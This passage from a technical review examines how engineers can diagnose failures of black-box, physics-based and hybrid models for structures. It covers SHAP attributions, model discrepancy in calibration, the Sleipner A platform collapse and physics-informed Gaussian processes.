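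Even a correct attribution describes the model, not the physical cause of the outcome it predicts. *Mechanical Strength Prediction of Steel-Polypropylene Fiber-based High-Performance Concrete* (2025) uses SHAP to conclude that more silica fume improves compressive strength. That may well be true, but the SHAP scores show only that the model predicts higher strength for mixes with more silica fume. If the laboratories that added silica fume also used less water, the model could attribute the strength gained from using less water to the silica fume.

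In *Beyond development*, Esteghamati, Bean and colleagues (2024) show how misleading post-hoc explanations can be in structural engineering. They used 164 laboratory tests of reinforced concrete walls to predict drift capacity, or how far a wall can sway before it fails. Two random forests were about equally accurate, with an R² of 0.51 and 0.52 on the test walls, although they shared only one of their four inputs, the wall's slenderness. SHAP gave substantial importance to the spacing of the reinforcement in one forest and to the strength ratio of the steel in the other. Esteghamati and colleagues think probably none of these additional inputs truly explains drift.

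As the amount of transverse reinforcement rose relative to the required amount, predicted drift capacity increased in one type of model and decreased in another. A designer who took the decrease as physical fact might leave out steel that the wall needs.

Attributions also cannot reveal an input that was left out of the model. Earlier research had identified wall shear stress as important, and a forest given all the other inputs predicted worse without it. Keeping only the inputs that ranked highest in that forest barely improved the predictions.

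In the same paper, importance scores did help the researchers design a better test. The second dataset contains 3,512 computer simulations of steel channels with slots cut into them. According to the importance scores, a forest relied mainly on the steel's thickness and the slots' length, which occur in only nine combinations, so the researchers tested models on combinations absent from the training data. The tuned forest's error rose nearly sevenfold, from 5,591 to 37,320, while that of a simple linear model rose only from 20,356 to 24,106.

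### Tests of faithfulness and stability

An attribution is faithful if the inputs with high scores really do drive the model's output. The usual test deletes those inputs and measures how much the prediction changes. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, applied it to networks that predict the remaining life of simulated jet engines. Each score belonged to one sensor at one moment. They set the 20% of readings with the highest scores to zero, which was the average after rescaling:

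| Method | Change in predicted life (cycles) | Agreement after 5% noise | Agreement after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients (adds up the output's sensitivity to each reading on the way from a baseline to its actual value) | 36 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Occlusion | 35 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Attention (the weight that a transformer network gives to each moment) | 13 | 0.98 | not tested |

Agreement is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the scores keep the same order. The attention scores hardly changed when the researchers added noise, yet they were the least faithful, so a stable heatmap can still be wrong. The attention scores came from a different network, though, which may partly explain their low faithfulness. The retraining figures come from only two networks and 40 engines, but they fit the argument of Caraker and colleagues. An engineer who retrained the model could get a noticeably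 different explanation for the same engine.

The stability of explanations under noise also varies between models. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) found that SHAP scores were stable for fault detectors but much more sensitive for a neural network that modelled energy use.

A deletion test needs a comparison with inputs deleted at random, because almost any deletion changes the output somewhat. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) provides this comparison for models that predict how companies transport goods. Deleting the five inputs that SHAP ranked highest changed the predicted probabilities by 19.3 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for LIME's top five and 5.9 for five random inputs. Both methods clearly identified inputs that the models use.

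Deleting an input can also create combinations that never occur in practice, such as a loaded bridge with zero strain. The prediction may then change because the combination is strange, even if the model doesn't normally rely on the deleted input. Some researchers avoid this by retraining the model without that input. But if they retrained the model 2a without gauge a, the new model could use gauge b and be just as accurate. Gauge a would then look unimportant even though the original model depended on it entirely.

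Different explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5. They add that methods with different baselines answer different questions, so a disagreement doesn't prove that either is wrong. But because methods disagree, a supplier could try several and present the most reassuring explanation.

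### Which causes of failure an attribution can expose

Of Cicirello's four causes of black-box failure, misleading correlations are the easiest to find with post-hoc explanations. If a bearing detector relies on the hum of a motor, a heatmap of the spectrogram may show a bright line at a frequency unrelated to the bearing, which an engineer can recognise at once. If the detector has memorised individual bearings, testing it on other bearings is a more reliable way to find the problem than a heatmap.

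Engineers can test in advance whether an explanation method would catch a particular shortcut. Sarpong and Commey describe a test in which researchers plant a known shortcut in the data, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether the method ranks it near the top. For bearings, an engineer could add a faint artificial tone to every faulty recording. Passing this test would show that the method can find a tone, but not necessarily a subtler pattern.

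Attributions can hide a confounder or make a model that corrects for one look confounded. In the earlier example of an invented bridge, the first detector used only natural frequency, so frequency would receive all of the attribution and temperature none. The better detector subtracts the measured frequency from the frequency expected at that temperature. It gives the damaged bridge in summer, at 25°C and 3.86 Hz, a damage score of 0.04. With the healthy bridge in winter as the baseline, frequency contributes +0.14 to that score and temperature contributes −0.10. Temperature has a large attribution because the detector corrects for it. An engineer who took every large temperature attribution as a sign of confounding would reject the better detector.

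Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, find that such misreadings can occur with only two inputs, and conclude that identifying and correcting them requires causal knowledge of how the data arose. In the bridge example, this means knowing that warmth lowers the frequency of a healthy bridge.

Whether the scores help an engineer find a faulty gauge depends on when the fault began. A gauge that suddenly starts to read too high will often receive an unusual score, so the engineer can check it first, although a working gauge nearby may receive one too. A gauge that read too high throughout training will look normal. The method will still divide the prediction among the measurements even if they contain no information about damage. Scores for Yan's detector could have shown which vibration frequencies it treated as unusual, but not that the accelerometers might barely register a crack in one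 member.

Poor training is the hardest cause to detect from a single explanation. Large scores for irrelevant inputs may suggest overfitting, but good and bad models can both produce plausible scores. Retraining the model and comparing the scores is more informative, though an engineer who does this can also compare the predictions directly.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin thinks explaining black boxes is usually the wrong approach. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue that people making high-stakes decisions should, where possible, use learned models that are readable by design, such as short decision trees. An explanation simplifies the black box, so it must be wrong somewhere. When a prediction looks odd, the engineer has to work out whether the model or the explanation is at fault. Heatmaps also don't show how the model uses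 what they highlight. Rudin and colleagues compare them to an estate agent who says that a price depends on the roof and the backyard but doesn't explain how.

Rudin and colleagues argue that there is no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, although black boxes are usually defended as more accurate. They say that most learning methods perform about equally well on tables of meaningful measurements. Many different models then come close to the best possible accuracy, and some are likely to be simple. Interpretable models also make mistakes in the data easier to spot, and correcting these mistakes improves accuracy. The main example Rudin and colleagues give is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict reoffending. It can require more than 130 inputs, and typing errors in these have affected results, yet it appears to be no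 more accurate than a small decision tree that uses only a few.

The steel channels support this argument, since the simple linear model beat the tuned forest on new combinations of thickness and slot length. In *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)*, Hamilton and Ali (2025) report that data-driven methods are generally more accurate than systems based on expert knowledge. This seems to contradict the argument but doesn't settle the matter, because rules written by experts are different from a decision tree fitted to data.

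Raw vibration data is a harder case for Rudin. She and her colleagues accept that neural networks have an advantage on raw data such as images and sound, but propose networks with a readable structure, such as ones that compare a new image with known examples. Most of their evidence for these networks comes from computer vision. Engineers can also convert vibration into a few meaningful quantities, such as its strength at the frequencies of known bearing faults, and fit a readable model to those, but this may lose information about faults nobody anticipated.

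Leblanc replies that explanations and readable models are complementary. A readable model does not by itself show which training records influenced it most, or how far an input would have to change to reverse a decision. Very different datasets can also produce the same fitted line, so engineers still need to look at the data. Explanation methods can supply some of this information, and if the model is readable, engineers can check the explanation against it.

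Leblanc is right that the two can be combined, but this is a weak argument for choosing a black box. Rudin's approach also has a limit, which the two strain gauges illustrate. Anyone can see that the model 2a ignores gauge b, but the formula doesn't show whether a or b is closer to the damage. An engineer would need to know where the gauges are and how the structure carries its load to work that out.

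As a practical compromise, an owner can ask the supplier to fit a readable model to the same measurements and test both models on components or periods absent from the training data. If the readable model does about as well, the owner has little reason to accept the black box. If the black box is clearly better, its attributions can help the owner's engineers decide which sensors to check and which further tests to run.

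## How physics-based models fail and when the cause can be found

An engineer can look for the cause of a physics-based model's failure in its stiffness and mass values, its description of the loads and supports, the physical laws it assumes, and the numerical method used to solve its equations. Cicirello holds that the modeller can potentially link a failure directly to incorrect parameters or assumptions. This works only if the modeller can use the measurements to tell one mistake from another, which is often impossible.

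### Two explanations for one frequency

Suppose a small bridge behaves like a weight on a spring, and its natural frequency falls by 5% in a year, from 4.00 Hz to 3.80 Hz. Since f = (1/2π)√(k/m), where k is stiffness and m is mass, the ratio k/m must have fallen to 0.95², or 0.9025, of its old value. A stiffness loss of about 9.8%, perhaps from a serious crack, would explain this. So would a mass increase of about 10.8% (1/0.9025 ≈ 1.108), perhaps from a new layer of asphalt or water trapped in a hollow deck. A mixture is also possible, such as 5% less stiffness and 5.3% more mass.

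Anyone can read this equation, but it does not identify the cause. The engineer has one measurement and two unknowns, and measuring the frequency more precisely would not help. The equation does show which other measurements would help. Suppose the engineer places 10 tonnes of concrete blocks on the bridge:

| | Stiffness fell by 9.8% | Mass rose by 10.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency without the blocks | 3.80 Hz | 3.80 Hz |
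| Frequency with the blocks | 3.62 Hz | 3.64 Hz |
| Extra sag under the blocks | 1.72 mm | 1.55 mm |

The two frequencies with the blocks differ by less than half a percent, and a few degrees of warming could hide that difference. The sags differ by 11%, so the engineer should measure the sag. The sag depends only on the stiffness, and once the engineer knows the stiffness, they can calculate the mass from the frequency.

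### Wrong supports and loads

A sag test can show that a beam has lost stiffness, but not where. The cause could be a crack or a loosened support. Supports have a large effect. Under an evenly spread load, a uniform beam with rigidly clamped ends sags one fifth as far as the same beam with ends that turn freely, and its lowest natural frequency is about 2.3 times as high. Real supports are usually between these two extremes.

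An engineer who wrongly assumes that a beam's ends are clamped will calculate too little sag. Parameter calibration, which adjusts the model's physical parameters until its output fits the measurements, can then hide the mistake. If the engineer adjusts only the steel's elastic stiffness, the fitted value will be too low. Measurements made elsewhere show that this stiffness is close to 200 gigapascals and varies little, so a fitted value of 120 would be a strong clue that something else is wrong. The clue is much weaker for a property such as soil stiffness, which varies so widely that almost any fitted value looks possible. Measuring how far the beam rotates at its supports would test the assumption directly.

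Errors in the assumed loads can look like errors in the material properties. In the crack-growth law, the growth per cycle is proportional to roughly the third power of the swing in stress. If the assumed swings are 10% too low, a crack grows about 37% faster than calculated, because 1/0.9³ is about 1.37. A material constant that is 27% too low has the same effect. An inspector who finds the crack deeper than expected can't tell which error is the cause, but an engineer with a strain gauge on the member can. The cause matters for the rest of the bridge because the same traffic loads probably went into the calculations for every other member.

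### When the structure does not behave as assumed

Many structural models assume that the structure is linear and does not change over time. Suppose that corrosion steadily lowers a bridge's stiffness from 100% to 90% of its original value over ten years. An engineer who fits one constant stiffness to all ten years of measurements will get about 95%, which is too high for the bridge today. The model still obeys Newton's laws, which illustrates Cicirello's point that physics-based predictions are physically consistent but not necessarily plausible. Fitting each year separately would show the decline.

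A wrong assumption about linearity can be harder to notice. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, studied a simple invented machine that turns effort x into work y. As O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, describes it, the machine really follows

y = 0.65x / (1 + x/20)

because friction and other losses take a larger share as the effort increases. The engineer's model leaves out these losses:

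y = θx

The parameter θ has a physical meaning. It is the machine's efficiency at very low effort, where losses are negligible, and its true value is 0.65. O'Hagan fitted θ to noisy readings taken over three ranges of effort, with these results (the figure after ± is the standard deviation of the estimate):

| Number of readings | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
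| 11 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.656 ± 0.038 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

With readings up to an effort of 4, the estimate of θ is about 0.57. The model fits well where the engineer has data. At an effort of 4, it predicts 2.26 units of work and the machine delivers 2.17. At an effort of 20, it predicts about 11.3 units, but the machine delivers 6.5.

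### Why more data can make matters worse

Noise in the readings and the fitting of a straight line to a curve both cause error in the estimate of θ. The error from noise averages out, so taking four times as many readings halves it. The error from the straight-line fit stays the same however many readings the engineer takes. With more readings, the estimate therefore settles on the slope of the best straight line, which is 0.565 for this range, instead of the true value of 0.65.

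In the middle column of the table, the true efficiency, 0.65, is 3 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 readings and more than 6 with 91. With more readings, an engineer who trusted the stated uncertainty would become more certain that the efficiency is not 0.65. The calculation of that uncertainty leaves out the possibility that the straight line is wrong for every value of θ.

More data can also expose the mistake if the engineer makes a separate estimate of the efficiency at low effort from each range of readings. This efficiency is a single number, so the estimates should agree apart from noise. With 91 readings in each range, the lowest range gives 0.611 and the highest 0.528. The gap is nearly four times its own standard deviation, which is good evidence that the model has the wrong form. With 11 readings, the values are 0.549 and 0.533, and noise could easily account for the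 difference. Few owners can afford to vary the load on a bridge so widely, but ordinary traffic may provide both light and heavy vehicles to compare.

A model can predict well even when its fitted parameters are wrong. In O'Hagan's second example, an object warms up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. Its initial heating rate is 10, and its temperature peaks at time 2.24. A simplified model fitted to 91 early readings, up to time 1, gives a heating rate of 10.57 but predicts the peak at 5.00. Fitting the same model to readings up to time 4 gives a much better peak time of 2.52 but a worse heating rate of 12.77. The second fit is better if an engineer needs only the peak. But choosing the fit that predicts better could badly mislead an engineer who infers damage from a fitted stiffness, because that inference depends on the parameter itself being right.

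### Separating a wrong parameter from a wrong model

The usual way to allow for an imperfect model comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*. In its simplest form, their equation is

measurement = model output + discrepancy + noise

or z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε. Here x stands for the known conditions, such as the load, and θ for the unknown physical parameters. Model discrepancy, δ, is the mismatch between reality and the model that remains even with the true parameter values, as Gardner, Rogers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning model discrepancy*, define it for structural dynamics.

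The difficulty is that a discrepancy can make up for any value of θ. These are two ways of dividing the simple machine's true output:

| Effort | True work | θ = 0.65: model + discrepancy | θ = 0.50: model + discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.30 − 0.12 | 1.00 + 0.18 |
| 4 | 2.17 | 2.60 − 0.43 | 2.00 + 0.17 |
| 20 | 6.50 | 13.00 − 6.50 | 10.00 − 3.50 |

Both versions are exact at every effort. Even an unlimited number of readings up to an effort of 4 would determine only the sum, not how it divides. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. More data improves predictions between the readings, because they need only the sum, but not predictions far beyond the readings, because nobody has observed the discrepancy there.

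Statisticians usually represent the unknown discrepancy as a random smooth curve that is zero on average. For the simple machine, O'Hagan reports that this made the estimate of θ much less certain, which was better than false confidence, but the estimate still missed the true value. It improved when the researchers used some knowledge of friction to assume that the discrepancy is zero at zero effort, starts off flat and then becomes increasingly negative. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan conclude that researchers can find the true parameter values only if they make realistic assumptions about the discrepancy.

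*Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (Woody, Ghaffari and Hund, 2019) similarly concludes that a systematic model error generally cannot be learned from the observed data alone. It proposes leaving the discrepancy out of the fit. Instead, the engineer specifies plausible kinds of discrepancy, simulates data with them, and adjusts the width of the interval for θ until such intervals contain the target value as often as they should. The resulting interval represents the uncertainty more accurately, but it is only as good as the engineer's idea of what might be wrong.

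### Predicting beyond the data

*Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) proposes a way to make the division unique. The method splits the mismatch into one part that remains when the parameters are right and other parts that disappear. The engineer must specify the average of the remaining part over chosen ranges of conditions. Without better information, the method sets that average to zero.

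The researchers tested the method on mirrors for the extreme ultraviolet light used to make computer chips. Heat makes the layers in these mirrors diffuse into each other, which reduces their reflectance. The physical model has two unknown parameters that describe this diffusion. They fitted it to samples heated to 400 degrees or less, then predicted the reflectance of samples heated to between 400 and 500 degrees. The method had a typical error of 0.011, compared with 0.030 for Kennedy and O'Hagan's approach, and all its 90% intervals contained the measured value.

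A third method, Bayesian projected calibration, gave false confidence on industrial data. It produced a narrow and stable estimate of both parameters, but its typical error was 0.113, and none of its 90% intervals contained the measured reflectance. Someone who judged the methods by how precisely they determined the parameters could have chosen this one.

Li and Xiong conclude that recovering the parameters accurately is the key to predicting outside the data. The mirror example cannot fully establish this, since nobody knows the true parameter values and the researchers modified the company's data to keep them confidential. The simple machine is also a counterexample. With the true θ of 0.65 and no discrepancy term, the straight line predicts 13.0 at an effort of 20, further from the true value of 6.5 than the 11.3 obtained with the wrong θ. The true parameter helps only if the physical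 model remains roughly valid in the new conditions or the engineer knows how it goes wrong there.

The default assumption that the discrepancy averages zero is also false for the simple machine, because friction can only reduce the work. Between efforts of 0 and 4, the discrepancy averages zero when θ is about 0.57, which is almost the same as the ordinary fit. In one set of simulations, Li and Xiong's estimates stayed accurate even when the assumed average was wrong, so the method may tolerate some error here. An engineer who knows the direction of the discrepancy should still use that knowledge.

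### Numerical error

A computer model can give a wrong answer even if its parameters, loads and physical laws are all right, because the computer solves the equations only approximately. A finite-element program divides the structure into small pieces, called elements, and allows the stress in each to vary only in a simple way. If the elements are too large or badly shaped, the program can miss a steep change in stress. Numerical error does not clearly fit either of the two causes of white-box model failure that Cicirello names, since the physical assumptions may be correct. O'Hagan lists "bugs, solution errors" among the reasons a simulation may differ from reality.

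Engineers usually check for numerical error by refining the mesh, which means using smaller elements until the answer stops changing. They can also run the problem in a different program or calculate the main forces by hand. These checks cost little compared with a structural failure, but they may not prevent one if nobody applies them in the right place, as happened with a Norwegian gas platform.

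### The loss of Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991, Norwegian Contractors was lowering the concrete base of the Sleipner A platform into a fjord near Stavanger. The base was 110 metres high and consisted of 24 hollow cells, four of which extended upwards as shafts. It had to go deeper than it would sit in service so that a deck could later float over it. The crew heard a loud bang, water rushed into one of the shafts, and the base sank within 18 minutes. Everyone escaped, but the total loss was about $700 million, according to Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*.

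The failure began in a tricell, a small triangular space between neighbouring cells. The tricells were open at the top and filled with seawater, so their walls had to resist the water pressure. At the ends of the walls, this pressure produced large shear forces, which tend to make one part of a wall slide past the next. The designers had calculated the forces by dividing the structure into 23,000 elements. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reports that the calculated shear forces in the area of the failure were 53% of the correct values, a shortfall of 47%. Other accounts give a shortfall of 43% or 45%.

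The designers also overestimated how much shear the walls could bear. Collins and colleagues calculated that, by the formulas in the Norwegian concrete code of 1977, the wall should have held up to the water pressure at a depth of 120 metres. It broke at the pressure of about 65 metres. The base had to withstand 70 metres safely, and a safety factor of 1.5 would have raised the requirement to 105. The wall would still have met that requirement on paper, so correcting the shear forces alone might not have saved it. Statoil, the oil company that had ordered the platform, also concluded that correct forces would not have produced a correct design, because the joint between the walls needed its own detailed analysis.

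The analysis underestimated the shear and the design code overestimated the wall's strength, so the designers stopped the stirrups, steel bars that tie the two faces of a wall together, just below the height where the wall failed. According to Collins and colleagues, continuing the stirrups upwards, or making another set of bars half a metre longer, would have let the wall withstand about 20 metres more water.

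### How investigators found the cause

The base had imploded, so investigators had only rubble on the seabed, witness reports, drawings and calculations. Statoil's team considered 24 other possible causes and worked out from the rate of the leak that more than one tricell wall must have cracked. According to *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004), which draws on internal reports and interviews with the engineers, the contractor's own committee first considered other possible sources of the leak, such as the places where large pipes passed through the concrete. When the committee showed the geometry of the tricells to Bernt Jakobsen, a senior engineer, he recognised that their corners put special demands on the reinforcement.

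SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute that advised Statoil, then recalculated the forces with different software and found much higher shear. Full-scale tests supported this result. Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) mentions eight test sections that the contractor commissioned. SINTEF concluded that the loss resulted from the combination of a badly inaccurate finite-element analysis and steel reinforcement that was too weakly anchored where the wall most needed it.

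Collins and Vecchio also built their own model for the engineering firm responsible for the design, and its first run predicted failure at a depth of 62 metres. They already knew the wall had failed at about 65 metres, so this agreement is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. The full-scale tests are more convincing because they did not depend on a computer model.

Statoil announced the cause in October, about two months after the sinking. The investigation supports Cicirello's claim, since the investigators could recalculate each step from the drawings and the assumed loads. But finding the cause took specialists, a second program and tests on large pieces of concrete, and it came too late to save the base.

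### Could the designers have found it first?

According to Wackers, engineers had discussed the badly shaped elements before construction. In October 1988, the firm that was to design the reinforcement brought up skewed elements, whose corners are not right angles. An outside verifier was concerned about long, narrow ones. Two consultants then reviewed every skewed element in the model. They asked for changes in several places, such as the domes on top of the cells, but the team left the skewed elements in the tricells as they were. The corners of these elements deviated from right angles by 13 and 26 degrees, and a handbook the team used described results as generally good for deviations of up to 45 degrees.

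Wackers concludes from this that there was "no error", because the designers followed accepted practice and only the investigation made their choices look like mistakes. He is right that hindsight makes the cause seem more obvious than it was. He also points out that Statoil needed a specific fault it could correct quickly, and that a legal claim against the contractor focused attention on the design team. But he accepts the technical findings, and the designers could have done a simple check on the shear force at the time.

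NAFEMS, an engineering simulation association, reworked the problem in *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), which shows how simple the check is. The two ends of a tricell wall share the water load equally, so the shear force at each end is half the pressure times the length of the wall. In the exercise's simplified geometry, the wall is 5 metres long, so at a depth of 65 metres the force is about 1.6 million newtons for each metre of height, the weight of roughly 160 tonnes. An engineer who compared this figure with the computer's would have noticed if nearly half the force was missing.

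The same exercise shows that a finer mesh is not always enough, because an engineer can still extract the wrong number from a reasonable mesh. One common method averages the stresses near the end of the wall and adds them up. On coarse meshes, this method gave the wrong direction for the shear force on one side of the section. On the finest mesh, the answers from the two sides still differed by about 20% of the true value. Adding up the forces at the corners of the elements gave the right shear.

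*The Loss of the Sleipner A Platform*, an undergraduate paper (Barry, 2013), reports that the designers did something similar by fitting a parabola to one stress value per element and extending it to the end of the wall, although the shear rises in a straight line. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a parabola fitted to accurate values from a straight line reproduces the line. The stress values themselves must have been wrong.

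Collins and colleagues report that engineers went back to hand calculation to design the whole replacement base, and that builders had completed most of it by the time new computer results were available.

### What visible assumptions give the engineer

The practical advantage of a physics-based model is that each suspected cause suggests a test:

| Suspected cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Wrong stiffness or mass | Measure the sag under a known weight as well as the frequency |
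| Wrong loads | Weigh vehicles or measure strain in the member |
| Wrong supports | Measure how far the structure turns or moves at its supports |
| Nonlinear behaviour | Fit the parameters to light and heavy loads separately and compare them |
| Deterioration | Fit each year separately and look for a trend |
| Numerical error | Refine the mesh, use a second program and check the main forces by hand |

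These tests require access to both the structure and the model. An owner who has only the model's results can measure the sag but can't refine the mesh.

The list also includes only the items somebody thought of. The Sleipner designers had considered the skewed elements and wrongly judged them acceptable. The strength formula came from the official concrete code, so they had little reason to suspect it. Cicirello classes uncertainties that engineers overlook out of ignorance as "unknown-unknowns".

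If every item passes its test and the predictions still disagree with the measurements, that is good evidence that the list is incomplete. But engineers can find such a disagreement only where they have taken measurements. The simple machine's model was off by just 4% at an effort of 4, so an engineer who never tested it at higher efforts would have had no reason to look for a missing cause.

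## Hybrid models that combine physics with data

A hybrid or grey-box model combines physical equations or constraints with parts learned from data. It suits problems like O'Hagan's simple machine, where an engineer knows the main law but not how friction reduces the work. The engineer can keep the law and have a computer learn the losses from measurements. An engineer's ability to find the cause of a failure then depends on how much of the model is learned and whether that part can be examined separately from the physics.

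### Three groups of hybrids

Cicirello divides hybrids into three groups, according to how much physics and data they use and how they join the two:

| Group | What the engineer supplies | What the computer learns | What an engineer can still read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-guided | A trusted physical model and a small or medium amount of data | The model's physical parameters, or loads that nobody measured | The equations and every fitted parameter |
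| Physics-encoded | Incomplete equations and a small or medium amount of data | The missing part, and any uncertain parameters | The known equations, and the learned part if it is simple enough to plot |
| Physics-informed | Physical constraints and a medium or large amount of data | The whole relation between inputs and output | The constraints, but not the learned relation |

Physics-guided modelling includes parameter calibration. In one of Cicirello's examples, researchers estimated several parameters of a detailed model of a bridge with two main girders from measurements along the span. An engineer can read each fitted value, but a low stiffness value may actually be caused by a loose support.

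Her example of a physics-encoded model is a laboratory rig with two surfaces that rub together. The researchers knew the equation for a weight on a spring but not the friction force, so they learned that force from data:

load = mass × acceleration + damping × velocity + stiffness × displacement + learned friction force

An engineer can plot the learned force against velocity and check that it opposes the motion, as friction must.

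The best-known physics-informed model is a neural network with a physical law in its loss function. For the weight on a spring, the network predicts the displacement u at each moment, and training minimises

average (u − measured displacement)² + w × average (ma + cv + ku − F)²

where v and a are the velocity and acceleration that follow from u. The second average is zero if the prediction obeys Newton's second law. A larger weight w brings the prediction closer to the law, but the network can still break it slightly if that improves the fit. An engineer can calculate how badly a prediction breaks the law, but cannot tell from the network's parameters why.

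Such networks are a poor choice when an ordinary solver already works. *Deep Learning in Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) rejects methods that are less accurate than proven solvers and about 10,000 times slower. To estimate material parameters, it recommends calculating how an ordinary solver's output changes with each parameter, which recovers the parameters to within 1% in seconds. In Cicirello's terms, this is a physics-guided method, and the engineer can still read its equations.

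The names of the groups are not standard. Bradley, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *From Grey-Box to Green-Box*, call all hybrids physics-informed.

### How Gaussian-process regression works

Gaussian-process regression predicts a value together with a standard deviation, and engineers can add physics to it in several places. The engineer starts with a first guess at the curve, the mean function μ(x). A second function, the kernel k(x, x′), describes how closely the true curve's deviations from that guess at two inputs x and x′ are related. Li, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Gaussian Process Regression for the Constitutive Modeling of Concrete*, give the prediction m and its variance s² at a new input x* as

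m(x*) = μ(x*) + k*ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ (y − μ(X))

s²(x*) = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ k*

Here y contains the readings, X contains their inputs, and I is the identity matrix. K contains the kernel values for all pairs of readings, k* contains those between the new input and each reading, and σₙ² is the noise variance. The prediction is the first guess plus a weighted sum of the differences between the readings and that guess.

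A Gaussian process usually uses the kernel σ² exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), which approaches zero as the inputs move apart, at a rate set by the length scale ℓ. In a black-box Gaussian process, the prior mean is typically zero or another constant.

Suppose an engineer has a single exact reading from the simple machine, 2.17 units of work at an effort of 4, and sets σ = 1 and ℓ = 2. These are the predictions with a first guess of zero and with the frictionless law y = 0.65x:

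| Effort | True work | First guess of zero | First guess of 0.65 × effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.17 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 1.31 | 3.64 |
| 20 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 13.00 |

At an effort of 6, the kernel is 0.61, so the black box predicts 0.61 × 2.17, or 1.31. The hybrid starts from the law's prediction of 3.90 and subtracts 0.61 times 0.43, the law's overestimate at the reading, which gives 3.64. The hybrid's error is less than half the black box's. At an effort of 20, the reading has practically no influence, so both models return to their initial predictions and are wrong by 6.5.

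The stated standard deviation at an effort of 20 is 1 in both cases, because the equation for s² contains neither the readings nor the first guess. In practice, engineers fit σ and ℓ to the data, so the readings affect the interval's width indirectly. But the formula does not widen the interval to account for the physics being wrong in unmeasured conditions.

An engineer can also put physics into the kernel. For a vibration with period p, a suitable choice is

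k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−2 sin²(π|x − x′|/p)/ℓ²)

The sine is zero when two moments are exactly one period apart, so the kernel is largest there and a reading from one cycle helps predict every later cycle. With the usual kernel, the reading's influence would soon fade.

### How much data the physics saves

Bradley and Cross (2026), in *Green Physics-Informed Machine Learning Models for Structural Health Monitoring*, tested the periodic kernel, multiplied by the usual one, on two problems. One was an invented wavy surface. The other was the vibration of a metal aircraft structure in a laboratory, where a shaker moved the wing at about 10 Hz. They increased the share of the input range that the training data covered until each model's error fell below 10, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 100 is no better than always predicting the average:

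| Data | No physics | Period known to within 10% | Period known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented surface | 80% (800 points) | 60% (600 points) | 20% (200 points) |
| Wing, original data | 70% (63 points) | 60% (54 points) | 30% (27 points) |
| Wing, denser data | 80% (1,600 points) | 60% (1,200 points) | 20% (400 points) |

Most of the saving came from knowing the period exactly. Bridge owners usually don't, because temperature and damage both change it. If an engineer fixes the frequency of a freely vibrating structure at 10 Hz in the model, and a 2% loss of stiffness lowers the true frequency to 9.9 Hz, the prediction will be half a cycle out five seconds after the last reading. It will then show the structure moving up when the structure is moving down.

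Bradley and colleagues made further comparisons, two of them on the Tamar Bridge, a suspension bridge in southwest England. In one, they predicted the deck's lengthwise movement using records from September to January. Cables expand in proportion to temperature, so the hybrid's physical part was a straight line fitted to the first 500 readings of temperature and movement. A Gaussian process then learned the difference between the line and the measured movement. The hybrid needed only the first 10% of the monitoring period to bring its error below 30, while the black box needed 30%. That same 30% also brought the black box's error below 10, for which the hybrid needed 70%.

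The line helped at first because early training data contained no cold weather, and a black box cannot extrapolate to it, but later the line became a handicap. Bradley and colleagues suggest that it did not fully describe the effect of temperature, and that what remained after subtracting it may have been harder to learn than the original movement. With neural networks instead of Gaussian processes, the hybrid needed less data to reach any required accuracy.

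In the other Tamar comparison, the hybrid and the black box predicted how strongly wind shakes the deck. The bridge runs east to west, so the hybrid's kernel switches to a quadratic lift force in strong winds from the north or south. Both models were trained only on winds up to 30 mph. The hybrid did better at every training size from 100 to 1,000 points, and more data from moderate winds did not help the black box match it.

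The benefit was smaller on other problems. For locating cracks in a plate by sound, a hybrid that included the plate's boundaries beat the standard black box with few readings but matched it at 600. To predict the strain in an aircraft wing, the researchers converted seven raw sensor readings into physical quantities such as forces. A neural network did slightly worse with these quantities than with the raw readings. A Gaussian process also did worse with them at first, but its error stayed at around 5, while the error of the black-box version rose once there were more than 500 data points.

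These results probably overstate the usual benefit, because Bradley and colleagues chose problems where they had already seen physics improve performance. The results still fit the worked example, though. Physics helps most when the model has to predict conditions absent from its training data and the physical law still roughly holds there.

### A constraint on the strength of concrete

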